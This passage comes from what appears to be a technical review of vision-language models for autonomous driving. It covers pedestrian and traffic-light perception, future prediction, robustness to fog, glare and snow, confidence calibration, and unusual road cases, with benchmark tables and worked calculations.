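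Two other studies report misses separately. *VLM-VPI* (2026) has a VLM describe the scene and a second language model reason about it using real-world examples. It missed 5.9% of the pedestrians who didn't yield to the car, a much lower rate than the general models above, but on different data. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (2026) tests a specialised model on another dataset, PSI 2.0, where it missed 19% of crossers and raised false alarms for 39% of the people who didn't cross. Its developers accept the false alarms for the sake of caution. Engineers can adjust that balance by moving the alarm threshold when a model outputs a probability, but they couldn't do so with Gemini's one-word answers in the JAAD test.

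#### Finding the pedestrian first

A driving model has to find pedestrians without boxes drawn around them. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) placed single pedestrians in the CARLA simulator and recorded how often three driving VLAs mentioned them in their written reasoning. At a distance of 10 to 20 metres, ORION, which learned to drive in CARLA, mentioned a person in its own lane only 25% of the time. Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 did so about 75% of the time, although NVIDIA trained them on real roads rather than in CARLA. All three mentioned a person walking across the road at least 98% of the time at the same distance. Movement may make people easier to notice, or the models may have learned to mention people who are moving. A model can brake for someone it doesn't mention, so these figures don't measure how the models drive.

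### Can it work out what happens next?

*Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces FutureVQA, a test of about 2,700 multiple-choice questions on what a scene will look like 1 to 12 seconds later. The model receives one image per second from the previous five seconds.

The first test was for consistency. Each model saw the image that a question was about, so it didn't have to predict anything. It answered each question four times, with the options in a different order each time, and had to be right every time. GPT-4o's score fell from 76.2% on a single try to 66.1%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's from 79.1% to 69.1%, and LLaVA-NeXT-13B's from 41.8% to 18.7%.

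Lucky guesses explain most of the apparent inconsistency in the models' answers. Suppose GPT-4o can reliably answer 66% of the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest. It would get 66% + 34% / 4 = 74.5% on a single try, close to its actual score of 76.2%. The chance of guessing right four times in a row is 1 in 256, so the repeated test removes nearly all of that luck. This makes it a fairer measure of the model's ability, and other multiple-choice tests of driving would benefit from it.

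The researchers then took the future image away and kept the four-times rule:

| Model | 1 second ahead | 4 seconds ahead | 12 seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 41.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 61.9% | 49.5% | 40.7% |
| LLaVA-Video | 53.7% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| The researchers' model, before training | 60.2% | 48.2% | 38.1% |
| The same model, after training | 60.8% | 50.7% | 43.6% |

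A fall over time is expected, since nobody can know what will come round a corner in 12 seconds, and human scores would be needed to show how much of the fall is avoidable. GPT-4o scored well above LLaVA-Video when it could see the image, but below it from four seconds on. Being good at describing a street evidently doesn't make a model equally good at predicting how it will change. Chang and colleagues also describe models that read the present scene correctly and then contradict themselves about what follows, or predict the right event at the wrong time.

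Their remedy, FutureAgent, needs no human labels. The original model describes the later images in a video, and a copy learns to write those descriptions from the earlier images alone, with more weight on the near future. To answer a question about a future moment, the copy describes the scene second by second up to that moment. This improved accuracy by 5.5 points for predictions 12 seconds ahead but only 0.6 points at one second, when predicting whether someone will step out matters most. Describing each second also delays the answer.

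### Reading the colour of a traffic light

A driver has to read a traffic light's colour, work out whether the light applies to the car's lane, expect it to change, and cope if it is dark, flashing or temporary. Reading the colour is the easiest of these if the light is close.

From far away, a traffic light is tiny. A camera that covers 60 degrees with 1,920 pixels has a focal length of 960 / tan 30° = 1,663 pixels. By the formula used earlier for a child's height, a lamp 0.3 metres across at 100 metres covers

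$$h = \frac{1663 \times 0.3}{100} \approx 5 \text{ pixels}$$

*Alpamayo-R1* cuts its images into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, so at 100 metres this lamp would fill about a tenth of one square. It would span the square's full width only at 36 metres. If the software first shrank the image to 448 pixels across, the lamp at 100 metres would cover about one pixel. A zoom camera helps, because halving the angle of view to 30 degrees roughly doubles the lamp's width in the image. This is presumably one reason why Alpamayo 1 has a zoom camera.

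Tests support this arithmetic. In 2023, GPT-4V misread a distant light until Wen and colleagues enlarged it. *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception* (2025) reports that most small VLMs distinguish colours very well overall, but that their accuracy falls almost linearly with distance. People's accuracy on the same synthetic images stayed high.

Once software has found a traffic light, it hardly needs a neural network to read the colour. *AnchorReasoning* (2026) applies a fixed rule to the bright pixels of lights whose outlines are already known, and the results matched human labels for 97.8% of 11,318 lights. Most of the errors involved amber. By contrast, three VLMs in *Nav-EE* (2025) identified the light's state correctly only 52% to 71% of the time on a Bosch dataset. Their accuracy rose to between 77% and 96% when the software used the navigation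 system to anticipate the task and stopped the computation at an earlier layer. Stopping early was meant to save time, so the gain in accuracy is surprising. It suggests that the models had detected the colour in earlier layers and then lost it in later ones.

#### Do driving models mention a red light?

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues also drove their three VLAs towards single traffic lights in CARLA, in clear weather and without other traffic. They recorded how often the written reasoning mentioned the light, and how often it then gave the right colour. Multiplying the two gives the share of the time that the text correctly reported a red light:

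| Distance to the light | ORION | *Alpamayo-R1* | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 m | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 10 to 20 m | 81% | 50% | 43% |
| Less than 10 m | 46% | 54% | 77% |

The cars drove at up to 8.5 m/s, about 31 km/h. At that speed, a car with a one-second delay and gentle braking at 3 m/s² needs 20.5 metres to stop. Beyond that distance, where the car should already be reacting, each of the three models reported the red light less than half the time. As with pedestrians, a model may still brake for a red light that its text doesn't mention.

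ORION's text got worse close to the light. Within 10 metres, it mentioned the light 86% of the time but correctly called it red in only 54% of those mentions. All other lights in the simulated town were green, so ORION may have been reading the wrong one.

### Which light applies to this lane?

A junction may have a green light for going straight on, a red arrow for turning left, and more lights visible at the next junction, so a driver has to work out which light applies. This kind of matching was hard for VLMs in VLADBench, where none scored above 52 points. *One Perception, All Maneuvers* (Zou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test, built from 5,147 front-camera images, that separates dangerous errors from merely annoying ones. For each image, a model must identify which colour applies to going straight, turning left, turning right and making a U-turn, and whether the signals allow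 each manoeuvre. If no signal applies to a manoeuvre, the right answer is "go".

All figures are percentages. The last two columns give the share of forbidden manoeuvres that a model allowed and the share of allowed manoeuvres that it forbade.

| Model | Colour right | Go or stop right | All four manoeuvres right | Wrongly "go" | Wrongly "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59.1 | 77.8 | 10.1 | 27.5 | 20.6 |
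| Gemma 4 31B | 46.5 | 67.0 | 1.0 | 36.0 | 32.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 54.4 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained for the task | 87.8 | 91.3 | 78.9 | 28.1 | 2.7 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5, trained for the task | 87.1 | 90.4 | 78.9 | 26.1 | 4.4 |
| The researchers' small model | 90.2 | 93.6 | 80.3 | 13.7 | 4.2 |

The error rates imply that "stop" is the right answer for about 24% of the manoeuvres. A program that always output "go" would therefore be right about 76% of the time, nearly as often as Qwen3.6-35B and more often than the other two untrained models. Nemotron rarely answered "go" for a forbidden manoeuvre, but it answered "stop" for almost half of the permitted ones, so a car that followed its answers would often stop at a green light.

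Training improved almost everything except the dangerous error of allowing a forbidden manoeuvre. The trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still allowed 28% of forbidden manoeuvres, about the same as the much larger untrained one. Most of the gain came from fewer "stop" answers when the car could go, as expected when "go" is usually the right answer in the training data.

The small model has 50 million parameters and no language model. It first finds the lights, then learns which ones matter for each manoeuvre. It made half as many dangerous errors as the trained VLMs, but an error rate of one in seven is far too high for a car that relies on the model alone. However, each answer comes from a single image, and a car could combine many images as it approaches the lights.

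### Running red lights in a simulator

One remedy is to give the VLM a separate light detector. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving with Modular Traffic Light and Sign Recognition* (Schmidt, Abdul Nazar and colleagues, 2025) does this for LMDrive and BEVDriver, two driving systems built on language models. When the detector finds a red light, it adds "Red light ahead, stop the vehicle!" to the prompt. The average number of red-light violations in CARLA fell from 3.74 to 1.34 for BEVDriver, but only from 5.86 to 5.11 for LMDrive.

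The detector made almost no mistakes on the researchers' test images, so the remaining violations probably have other causes. LMDrive may not reliably obey the sentence. The add-on also chooses crudely between several lights, going with the most common colour and picking red if there is a tie. At a junction with two green lights for going straight and one red arrow for turning left, it would tell a car turning left to go. Schmidt and colleagues mention an alternative rule, choosing the largest and highest light, which also often fails at complex junctions. A detailed map can show which light belongs to which lane, if the map is up to date and the car knows exactly where it is.

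A high count of red-light violations in CARLA can reflect poor timing at amber, or just a difference in where the driving model and CARLA place the start of the junction. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) examines 110 red-light violations by a driving network that isn't a VLM. In about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line. CARLA still counts a violation if the car isn't fully inside the junction when the light turns red.

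The penalty for running a red light is also fairly mild. In Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA, it multiplies the score for a route by 0.70, according to *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026). A car that completes its route but runs one red light gets 70 out of 100. Under one version of the rules, driving too slowly carries the same penalty.

### Stop or go at amber?

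When a light turns amber, the car should stop if it can do so comfortably and otherwise carry on. With speed $v$, a delay $t$ before the brakes act, and braking $a$, the distance needed to stop is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car that starts braking after a one-second delay and slows at 3 m/s² needs 13.9 + 32.2 = 46 metres to stop. If the amber lasts three seconds, a car that keeps its speed covers 42 metres before the light turns red. A car 44 metres from the line when the light changes to amber can therefore neither stop gently nor reach the line before red. Cutting the delay to half a second shortens the stopping distance to 39 metres, so the car can always do one or the other. Each tenth of a second the model takes to answer adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance.

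At 46 metres, the lamp in the earlier example is still only 11 pixels across. The model also has to know how far away the stop line is. In the test by Ishihara and colleagues, GPT-4o judged distances to within 25% only about a third of the time, and a 25% error at 46 metres is more than 11 metres. It makes more sense to let ordinary software do this calculation from the car's measured speed and position, and to use the VLM, if at all, to recognise the signal.

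A careful driver also anticipates when a light will change. A light that has been green for a long time may be about to change, and a pedestrian signal that starts to flash can be another clue. There appear to be no published tests of whether VLMs use such clues. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues froze every light at red or green, and Zou and colleagues used single images, which can't show how long a light has been green. Amber is also rare in recordings because it is brief. The CARLA images that Schmidt and colleagues used to fine-tune their detector have labels for red and green only.

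### Dark, flashing and temporary signals

There is even less evidence on unusual signals. Schmidt and colleagues' detector has a category for lights that are off, but the add-on has no message for it, and they report no separate results. This category matters to drivers because, when the lights at a junction are off, right of way depends on signs or general rules.

Flashing lights are hard for a model that sees only a moment at a time. Alpamayo 1 receives four images from each camera, which together span 0.3 seconds. If an amber light flashes once a second and is on for half of that time, it switches on or off every 0.5 seconds, so a span of 0.3 seconds includes a switch 60% of the time. In the other 40%, the light is either on in all four images or off in all four, so the model can't tell from them that it is flashing. Software that stores the light's state from one plan to the next would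 solve this without a better VLM.

Temporary lights at roadworks won't be on a map made before the work began, so the car has to notice them and decide from the image alone which lane they control. A VLM's general knowledge might help with this, or with a police officer waving traffic through a red light, but the results on ordinary junctions give little reason to assume it will.

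## What do rain, fog, snow and glare do to its answers?

Bad weather and glare change the pixels a vision-language model receives. Low sun or an oncoming headlight can send a camera more light than its sensor can record. The affected pixels then saturate, meaning they all take the maximum value, usually 255, and nothing in that patch shows whether it was sky, road or a child. Drops on the lens blur parts of the image. Snow covers lane markings, and a wet road reflects lights, so a red lamp can appear a second time on the asphalt. Tests of ordinary object detectors show similar problems. In one test by Tran-Le and colleagues (2025), a detector mistook a car for a bus under sun flare.

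Fog removes contrast, and it removes more the farther away an object is. If an object at distance $d$ has brightness $J$ in clear air, and the fog itself has brightness $A$, the camera records

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $\beta$ depends on how dense the fog is. Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of the contrast is left, which makes $\beta$ about 3 divided by the visibility. When visibility is 100 metres, a ball 16 metres ahead keeps 62% of its contrast with the road, and a car 50 metres ahead keeps 22%.

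If glare saturates the whole 28-by-28-pixel area behind one of *Alpamayo-R1*'s tokens, the token can contain only white and whatever the encoder mixes in from neighbouring areas. A drop on the lens damages the tokens in one part of the image, while fog weakens most of them. Damage to a small area probably stays fairly local at this stage. In *What Do They See?* (2026), removing an object from the images mostly changed that object's own tokens in Alpamayo 1, except for buses, whose removal also changed many tokens elsewhere.

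### Testing five models on damaged images

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues added artificial damage to road images and measured both accuracy and confidence in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026. They tested three general models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B) and two driving models (DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo 1.5) on four sets of questions:

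- DrivingVQA has multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests, each with a photograph and two to four options. The researchers used 1,000 of them.
- NuScenes-QA-mini has 1,117 questions about which objects are present, how many there are, what they are doing and how they compare. The models answer in their own words, and GPT-4 judges answers that differ in wording from the reference.
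- STRIDE-QA is the Tokyo test of distance and direction, again with 1,000 questions.
- Open Spatial Reasoning has only 50 questions, about the position of things in a single image.

Each image had four damaged versions, with glare, fog, horizontal motion blur or "lens occlusion", which means two to four heavily blurred ellipses that resemble drops or dirt. The glare is a bright spot that fades with distance from its centre $(c_x, c_y)$:

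$$I' = \min\!\left(255,\; I + 255\,\alpha\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(x-c_x)^2 + (y-c_y)^2}{2r^2}\right)\right)$$

The software picks the glare's centre at random, the strength $\alpha$ between 1 and 1.5, and the radius $r$ between 150 and 300 pixels. With $\alpha = 1.25$ and $r = 200$, everything within 134 pixels of the centre turns pure white. At the image size *Alpamayo-R1* uses, that disc covers about 72 tokens. If a dark ball with a brightness of 40 lies on a road with a brightness of 160, both 200 pixels from the centre, the glare would add 193 to each. The ball rises to 233, but the road is capped at 255, so the difference between them shrinks from 120 to 22.

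These are the shares of correct answers, in percent. For the theory questions, the table gives only the worst of the four damaged results.

| Model | Theory, clean | Theory, worst | Objects, clean | Glare | Fog | Motion blur | Lens occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 | 53.8 | 42.1 | 29.5 | 40.6 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 | 53.3 | 38.0 | 29.8 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
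| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 | 51.6 | 44.5 | 37.2 | 42.3 | 39.8 | 44.7 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 | 50.7 | 35.3 | 36.4 | 37.7 | 36.3 | 37.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5 | 44.3 | 50.0 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |

No kind of image damage lowered any model's score on the theory questions by more than 2.2 points, a drop that could be chance. On the questions about objects, glare lowered Qwen's score by 12.6 points, or nearly a third of its correct answers. Alpamayo 1.5's score fell by 4.9 points with glare and slightly more with blur and lens occlusion. DriveFusionQA's small gains are probably noise.

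#### Why the theory test looks robust

Many theory questions have the same answer whatever the photograph shows. A model trained on text about stopping distances can answer without the image that drivers should leave a larger gap in the rain.

Suppose that 80 of 100 theory questions can be answered from general knowledge, and that glare hides the necessary detail in a fifth of all images. Glare then affects only four questions. If each has two options, the model can still get two right by guessing, so accuracy falls by two points. If all 100 questions depend on the image and are hard to guess, the same glare lowers accuracy by up to 20 points.

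The scores also had little room to fall, because the models got only 45% to 56% on clean images, and guessing gets 25% to 50% on questions with two to four options. Running the test without images, as Xie and colleagues did for DriveBench, would show how much of that score depended on the photographs.

The two smaller or harder test sets add little evidence. On STRIDE-QA, the models got between 9% and 18% of questions right with clean images, so degrading the images could hardly lower their scores. On Open Spatial Reasoning, Qwen's score rose from 42% to 50% under glare, a difference of four questions.

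### Does confidence fall when accuracy does?

A wrong answer is less dangerous if it comes with low confidence, because the car can then slow down or rely on other sensors. This works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into $B$ groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in group $b$:

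$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

For example, a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them right, which is 70%. It gives another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 22 right, or 55%. The gaps are 20 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 5 = 14 points.

Qwen's ECE on the object questions was 49.5 with clean images and 63.4 with glare. If Qwen was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare. Its confidence apparently didn't fall, even though it gave nearly a third fewer correct answers with glare.

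The table shows the same calculation for all five models on the object questions. The estimate is less certain for models with a low ECE, because they may be underconfident in some groups.

| Model | ECE, clean | ECE, glare | Estimated confidence, clean | Estimated confidence, glare | AUROC, clean | AUROC, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 49.5 | 63.4 | 92% | 93% | 67.0 | 60.0 |
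| Gemma4-E4B | 54.7 | 63.3 | 93% | 93% | 63.5 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 29.5 | 40.4 | 74% | 78% | 64.7 | 52.1 |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 23.8 | 22.0 | 59% | 58% | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 19.1 | 21.9 | 69% | 67% | 51.7 | 55.2 |

ECE doesn't measure whether a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 40% of the time and always has 40% confidence gets a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence is useless for deciding when to slow down. The last two columns measure this separation. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50 is no better than a coin toss. The score Mammen and colleagues used here also takes into account how much the answer depends on the important parts of the image. Glare brought LLaVA-OneVision's AUROC close to 50. Alpamayo 1.5 had the lowest ECE on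 clean images, but its AUROC was close to 50 even on those.

They also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where a right answer is 1 and a wrong one is 0. An answer given with 90% confidence has a squared difference of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. On a scale of 0 to 100, giving every answer 50% confidence would score 25. Qwen's score on the object questions worsened from 47.5 to 60.0 under glare.

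All of these figures are about answers to questions. A planned path may come with no confidence score to calibrate. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) points out that the released Alpamayo 1.5 provides no score or likelihood for its trajectories. Developers could sample several paths and treat a wide spread as a warning, but sampling takes time, and the paths won't necessarily spread out when the image is bad.

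### Can highlighting the evidence help?

A model may detect the right part of an image and still answer wrongly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined attention in *Seeing but Not Believing*. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each token contributes to the next step of the computation. In the models they studied, the early layers gave most weight to the question. Some deeper layers concentrated on the part of the image that contained the answer, often even when the final answer was wrong.

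A method called visual evidence augmentation (VEA) builds on this and needs no training. About 100 images with the evidence already marked are enough to find the layers whose attention best picks out that evidence. For a new question, the software averages the attention in those layers, removes isolated spikes, smooths the result and blends it into the image so the important regions stand out. The model then answers using the altered image.

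Mammen and colleagues tried VEA on their clean and damaged images. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Model | Theory, clean | Theory, glare | Objects, clean | Objects, glare | Distance, clean | Distance, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +3.2 | +0.7 | −0.2 | +5.4 | +6.0 | +8.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | +0.8 | −0.6 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 | +0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | +0.5 | 0.0 | −4.0 | −2.4 | +3.3 | +1.7 |
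| DriveFusionQA-4B | +1.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 | +0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | +7.4 | +6.7 | +8.0 | +3.2 | −4.1 | −3.0 |

VEA recovered less than half of what Qwen lost to glare on the object questions. This is plausible because highlighting a saturated patch can't restore what was in it. With VEA, Alpamayo 1.5 improved most on the theory and object questions but got worse at distance and direction. Mammen and colleagues suggest the decline occurred because VEA adds no information about motion between frames. On the theory questions, Alpamayo's accuracy rose but its confidence became less reliable.

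Two details make Alpamayo's gains harder to interpret. Its version of VEA used layers 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36, although the method is supposed to work because of what deeper layers attend to. On the theory questions, the listed settings allow answers of up to 512 tokens with VEA but only 128 without it. If the 128-token limit cut off some answers, part of the gain didn't come from highlighting. The token limit can't explain the gains on the object questions, where no such difference is listed.

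VEA usually added less than a second per question, but it added about three seconds for DriveFusionQA on STRIDE-QA. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in that time.

### Tests in more conditions and in real weather

Mammen and colleagues based their four kinds of damage on the broader *Unstructured Scene Benchmark* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which applies 20 kinds involving light, weather, sensors and visibility. It gives seven open models six camera views plus data on the car's motion, using scenes from *Impromptu VLA* (2025), a dataset of unusual roads. Multiple-choice questions about planning count for more than others, following a ranking by experts. An AI grader scores the written answers separately for coherence and for whether they match the image. The separate scores are useful because, according to Mammen and colleagues' summary, models could still give plausible answers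 when the image was badly degraded, as in DriveBench.

For *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*, Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026) collected 509 real dashcam clips, with and without snow and with and without a hazardous event. Models recognised winter weather 97% to 99% of the time but correctly judged whether there was an accident only 51% to 79% of the time. Showing them five frames per second rather than one generally helped. Snow is easy to recognise because it fills the image, whereas a collision may involve a few pixels for a second or two. These accuracy figures don't show how much of the difficulty with accidents was due to the snow.

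*AD2-Bench* (2025) is larger, with 10,000 real images of bad weather and complex scenes and 70,000 questions that experts annotated by hand.

#### Cautious answers in fog and snow

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ObsDriveBench*, used recordings of real fog, rain, sleet and snow from a dataset called K-Radar. Their test has about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on roughly 1,300 moments, and includes lidar and radar data drawn as pictures from above. Some questions ask how well a given sensor can detect a given object, others where objects are, and the rest what is risky and what the car should do. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

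| Model | What each sensor can detect | Where objects are | Find the risk | Choose a cautious action | Judge whether a path is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 41.9 | 61.0 | 53.3 | 92.2 | 54.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 88.0 | 68.3 | 99.8 | 72.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 41.4 | 67.1 | 60.1 | 99.8 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 43.7 | 48.9 | 55.1 | 94.7 | 52.2 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 14.3 | 32.6 | 56.8 | 99.6 | 42.5 |
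| ObsDrive, trained for the task | 65.3 | 83.9 | 61.3 | 99.4 | 99.0 |

Nearly every model chose a cautious action when visibility was poor, but most were much worse at identifying the danger. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models recognise a need for caution without understanding exactly what is risky. The high scores for caution may not show even that if the cautious option is nearly always right, as "going ahead" usually is in DriveLM. Slowing down in fog makes a car safer, but it still has to steer around hazards such as a stopped lorry.

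Gemini may lead partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro refined the test's labels and questions before people checked them. Alpamayo's very low score in the first column is probably a poor measure of its driving. It got only 4% of the radar questions right, far below what guessing would give, so it may often have failed to pick a valid option.

Yan and colleagues also write that most models did best in normal weather. Their breakdown by weather, which covers only the questions about what a single sensor can detect, doesn't support this. Of the 11 models that hadn't trained on the task, seven did best in some kind of bad weather. GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather, 38% in fog and 54% in sleet. Each kind of weather has different scenes, so the sleet scenes may have had easier questions.

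Their own model gives better evidence that weather matters. After training only on scenes in normal weather, it scored 65% on these sensor questions in normal weather but 37% in snow and 38% in sleet. Further training on scenes in bad weather raised the scores to 63% in snow and 67% in sleet, which largely fixed the problem, at least on questions of the same type.

### Does artificial weather predict the real thing?

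Artificial damage lets researchers compare answers about the same scene with and without it, so any change must come from the damage or from chance. But the damage has to resemble real weather. Mammen and colleagues' fog mixes the image with a cloudy white pattern at an opacity of 40% to 80%, regardless of distance. The ball 16 metres ahead therefore loses as much contrast as a car at 100 metres, whereas real fog hides the car long before the ball. Their sun glare can also appear in the middle of the road instead of in the sky.

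*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the segmentation models that cope best with artificial damage to images also cope best with real photographs taken in bad conditions. Segmentation models label every pixel of an image as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on the same clear-weather scenes. A correlation of 1 between the two sets of scores would mean that they rise and fall together perfectly.

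| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 kinds | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificially damaged images are a reliable substitute for real bad conditions overall, and even that researchers don't need to photograph those conditions. That seems too strong for fog and night. A model's score in artificial fog is a fairly poor guide to how it ranks in real fog, and a developer would do better to use the frost images. Even a high correlation only helps to rank models, not to predict how many errors one will make in a real snowstorm. VLMs may also behave differently from segmentation models, and there appears to be no similar comparison for them.

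### What happens to the planned path?

A model might give worse answers in fog and still steer well, or the reverse. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested planned paths on 250 nuScenes scenes with six kinds of artificial damage at three strengths. They compared UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end planners without a language model, with VLM-based planners, two of which (DriveVLM and OpenEMMA) they rebuilt from the published descriptions. The test was open-loop, so the collision rates count planned paths that would have hit something in the recording.

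| Planner | Path error, clean (m) | Fog | Snow | Collisions, clean | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.66 | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.13% | 0.56% | 0.69% |
| VAD | 0.72 | 0.75 | 1.11 | 0.22% | 0.30% | 0.89% |
| DriveVLM | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.29% | 0.44% | 0.49% |
| OpenEMMA | 0.95 | 1.08 | 1.10 | 0.58% | 0.57% | 0.58% |
| RoboDriveVLM, cameras only | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.18% | 0.29% | 0.21% |

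UniAD had the fewest collisions on clean images but about five times as many in snow. The VLM planners' collision rates changed less, and Liao and colleagues conclude that language-driven models are more robust to damaged sensors. Another explanation is that DriveVLM also receives the car's path over the last two seconds, and OpenEMMA receives the car's speed and curvature over the last five. Snow on the camera doesn't affect these inputs. OpenEMMA had the highest collision rate of the five on clean images and almost the same rate in every other condition, so it seems to barely use its camera rather than cope well with snow.

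#### Alpamayo in the fog

Two NVIDIA researchers, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), ran a larger test of the company's own model, *Alpamayo-R1*. In *Lost in Fog*, they gave it 1,996 recorded clips, each in one clean version and eight damaged ones. They simulated fog using a physical model of light scattering, and the heavy fog was meant to match a visibility of about 100 metres.

The average path error over 6.4 seconds hardly changed. It was 2.00 metres with clean images, 2.06 with strong brightness (a rough imitation of sun glare), 2.09 in heavy fog and 2.30 with the strongest sensor noise. The error rose most, by up to about 0.35 metres, in clips with a stop signal or a car to follow. The data on the car's recent motion stayed intact, which presumably kept many of the paths close to the right one.

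Priyadershi and Frtunikj warn that the averages hide large changes. They measured how far each path moved from the clean version by adding up the squared distances at all 64 positions and taking the square root. By this measure, 47% of paths moved by more than 5 metres in heavy fog, and 71% did with the strongest noise. They describe this as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed, but a path that is 0.63 metres off at every position already counts as 5 metres (0.63 × √64). An offset of 0.63 metres can matter in a narrow lane, but it is much less than the lane's width.

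The written reasons changed too, in 34% of the clips in heavy fog and 39% in the dark. In one example with severe noise, the model stopped mentioning the car ahead and wrote that nothing needed attention. It never hedged, and it used the same words to say the lane was clear whether the image was sharp or damaged. This matches the flat confidence that Mammen and colleagues measured in Qwen.

When the reason changed, the path moved about five times as far as when the reason stayed the same, so Priyadershi and Frtunikj propose using a changed reason as an alarm. A car in real fog has no clear version of the scene to compare with, so they suggest comparing consecutive moments instead. Part of the link between reason and path may be an artefact. They started each pair of runs from the same random numbers, but a reason of a different length probably uses a different number of them, so the path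 then starts from different ones. Rerunning the clean clips with new random numbers would show how far the paths move without any fog.

Cleaning up the images with simple filters barely helped, and none of the six standard filters tested made a statistically significant difference. The filters seemed to help where image damage had moved the path most and to do harm where the damage had moved it least, so the researchers recommend filtering only badly degraded images. But some of this pattern would appear even with a useless filter, because any change that reshuffles the paths tends to bring the most extreme cases back towards the average.

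## How does it cope with unusual roads?

Driving logs contain few examples of unusual roads. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.4 million miles of Waymo's logs for situations such as closed roads, animals in the lane and cyclists losing control. Software picked out 0.1% of the distance, and human reviewers kept 30% of that, or about 0.03% of the total. A VLM's general knowledge from the web is supposed to make up for this lack of examples, so it should help most in these situations.

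But most of that knowledge comes from ordinary roads, and some of it is wrong on unusual ones. The table gives a hypothetical example for each kind.

| Kind of road | Case | Knowledge that helps | Knowledge that misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed layout | Cones lead across a solid line | Cones mark the way through roadworks | Cars mustn't cross a solid line |
| No clear edges or lanes | A lorry approaches down the middle of a village track | Drivers pull over to make room | Each direction has its own half of the road |
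| Foreign rules | A car in Japan wants to turn right at a red light | Red means stop | In the United States, drivers may often turn right on red |
| Strange object | The van ahead carries bicycles on a rack | Racks hold bicycles without riders | A bicycle on the road is a cyclist |
| Blocked or flooded road | Water fills an underpass | Still water may be deep | A flat, shiny surface in rain is wet asphalt |

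### Strange objects

The first large test of VLMs on such scenes was CODA-LM, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models on Self-driving Corner Cases*, built from 9,768 real road images with unusual objects. A model has to describe everything in the scene that matters to the driver, explain one object inside a red box, and give driving advice. GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference answer, without seeing the image, and people checked its marks. These are the scores out of 100 on the 500 test images:

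| Model | Whole scene | Marked object | Driving advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57.5 | 56.3 | 63.3 |
| InternVL 1.5 (20 billion parameters) | 38.4 | 61.5 | 41.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 25.2 | 51.4 | 27.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 19.3 | 42.1 | 23.2 |
| CODA-VLM, trained for the task | 55.0 | 77.7 | 58.1 |

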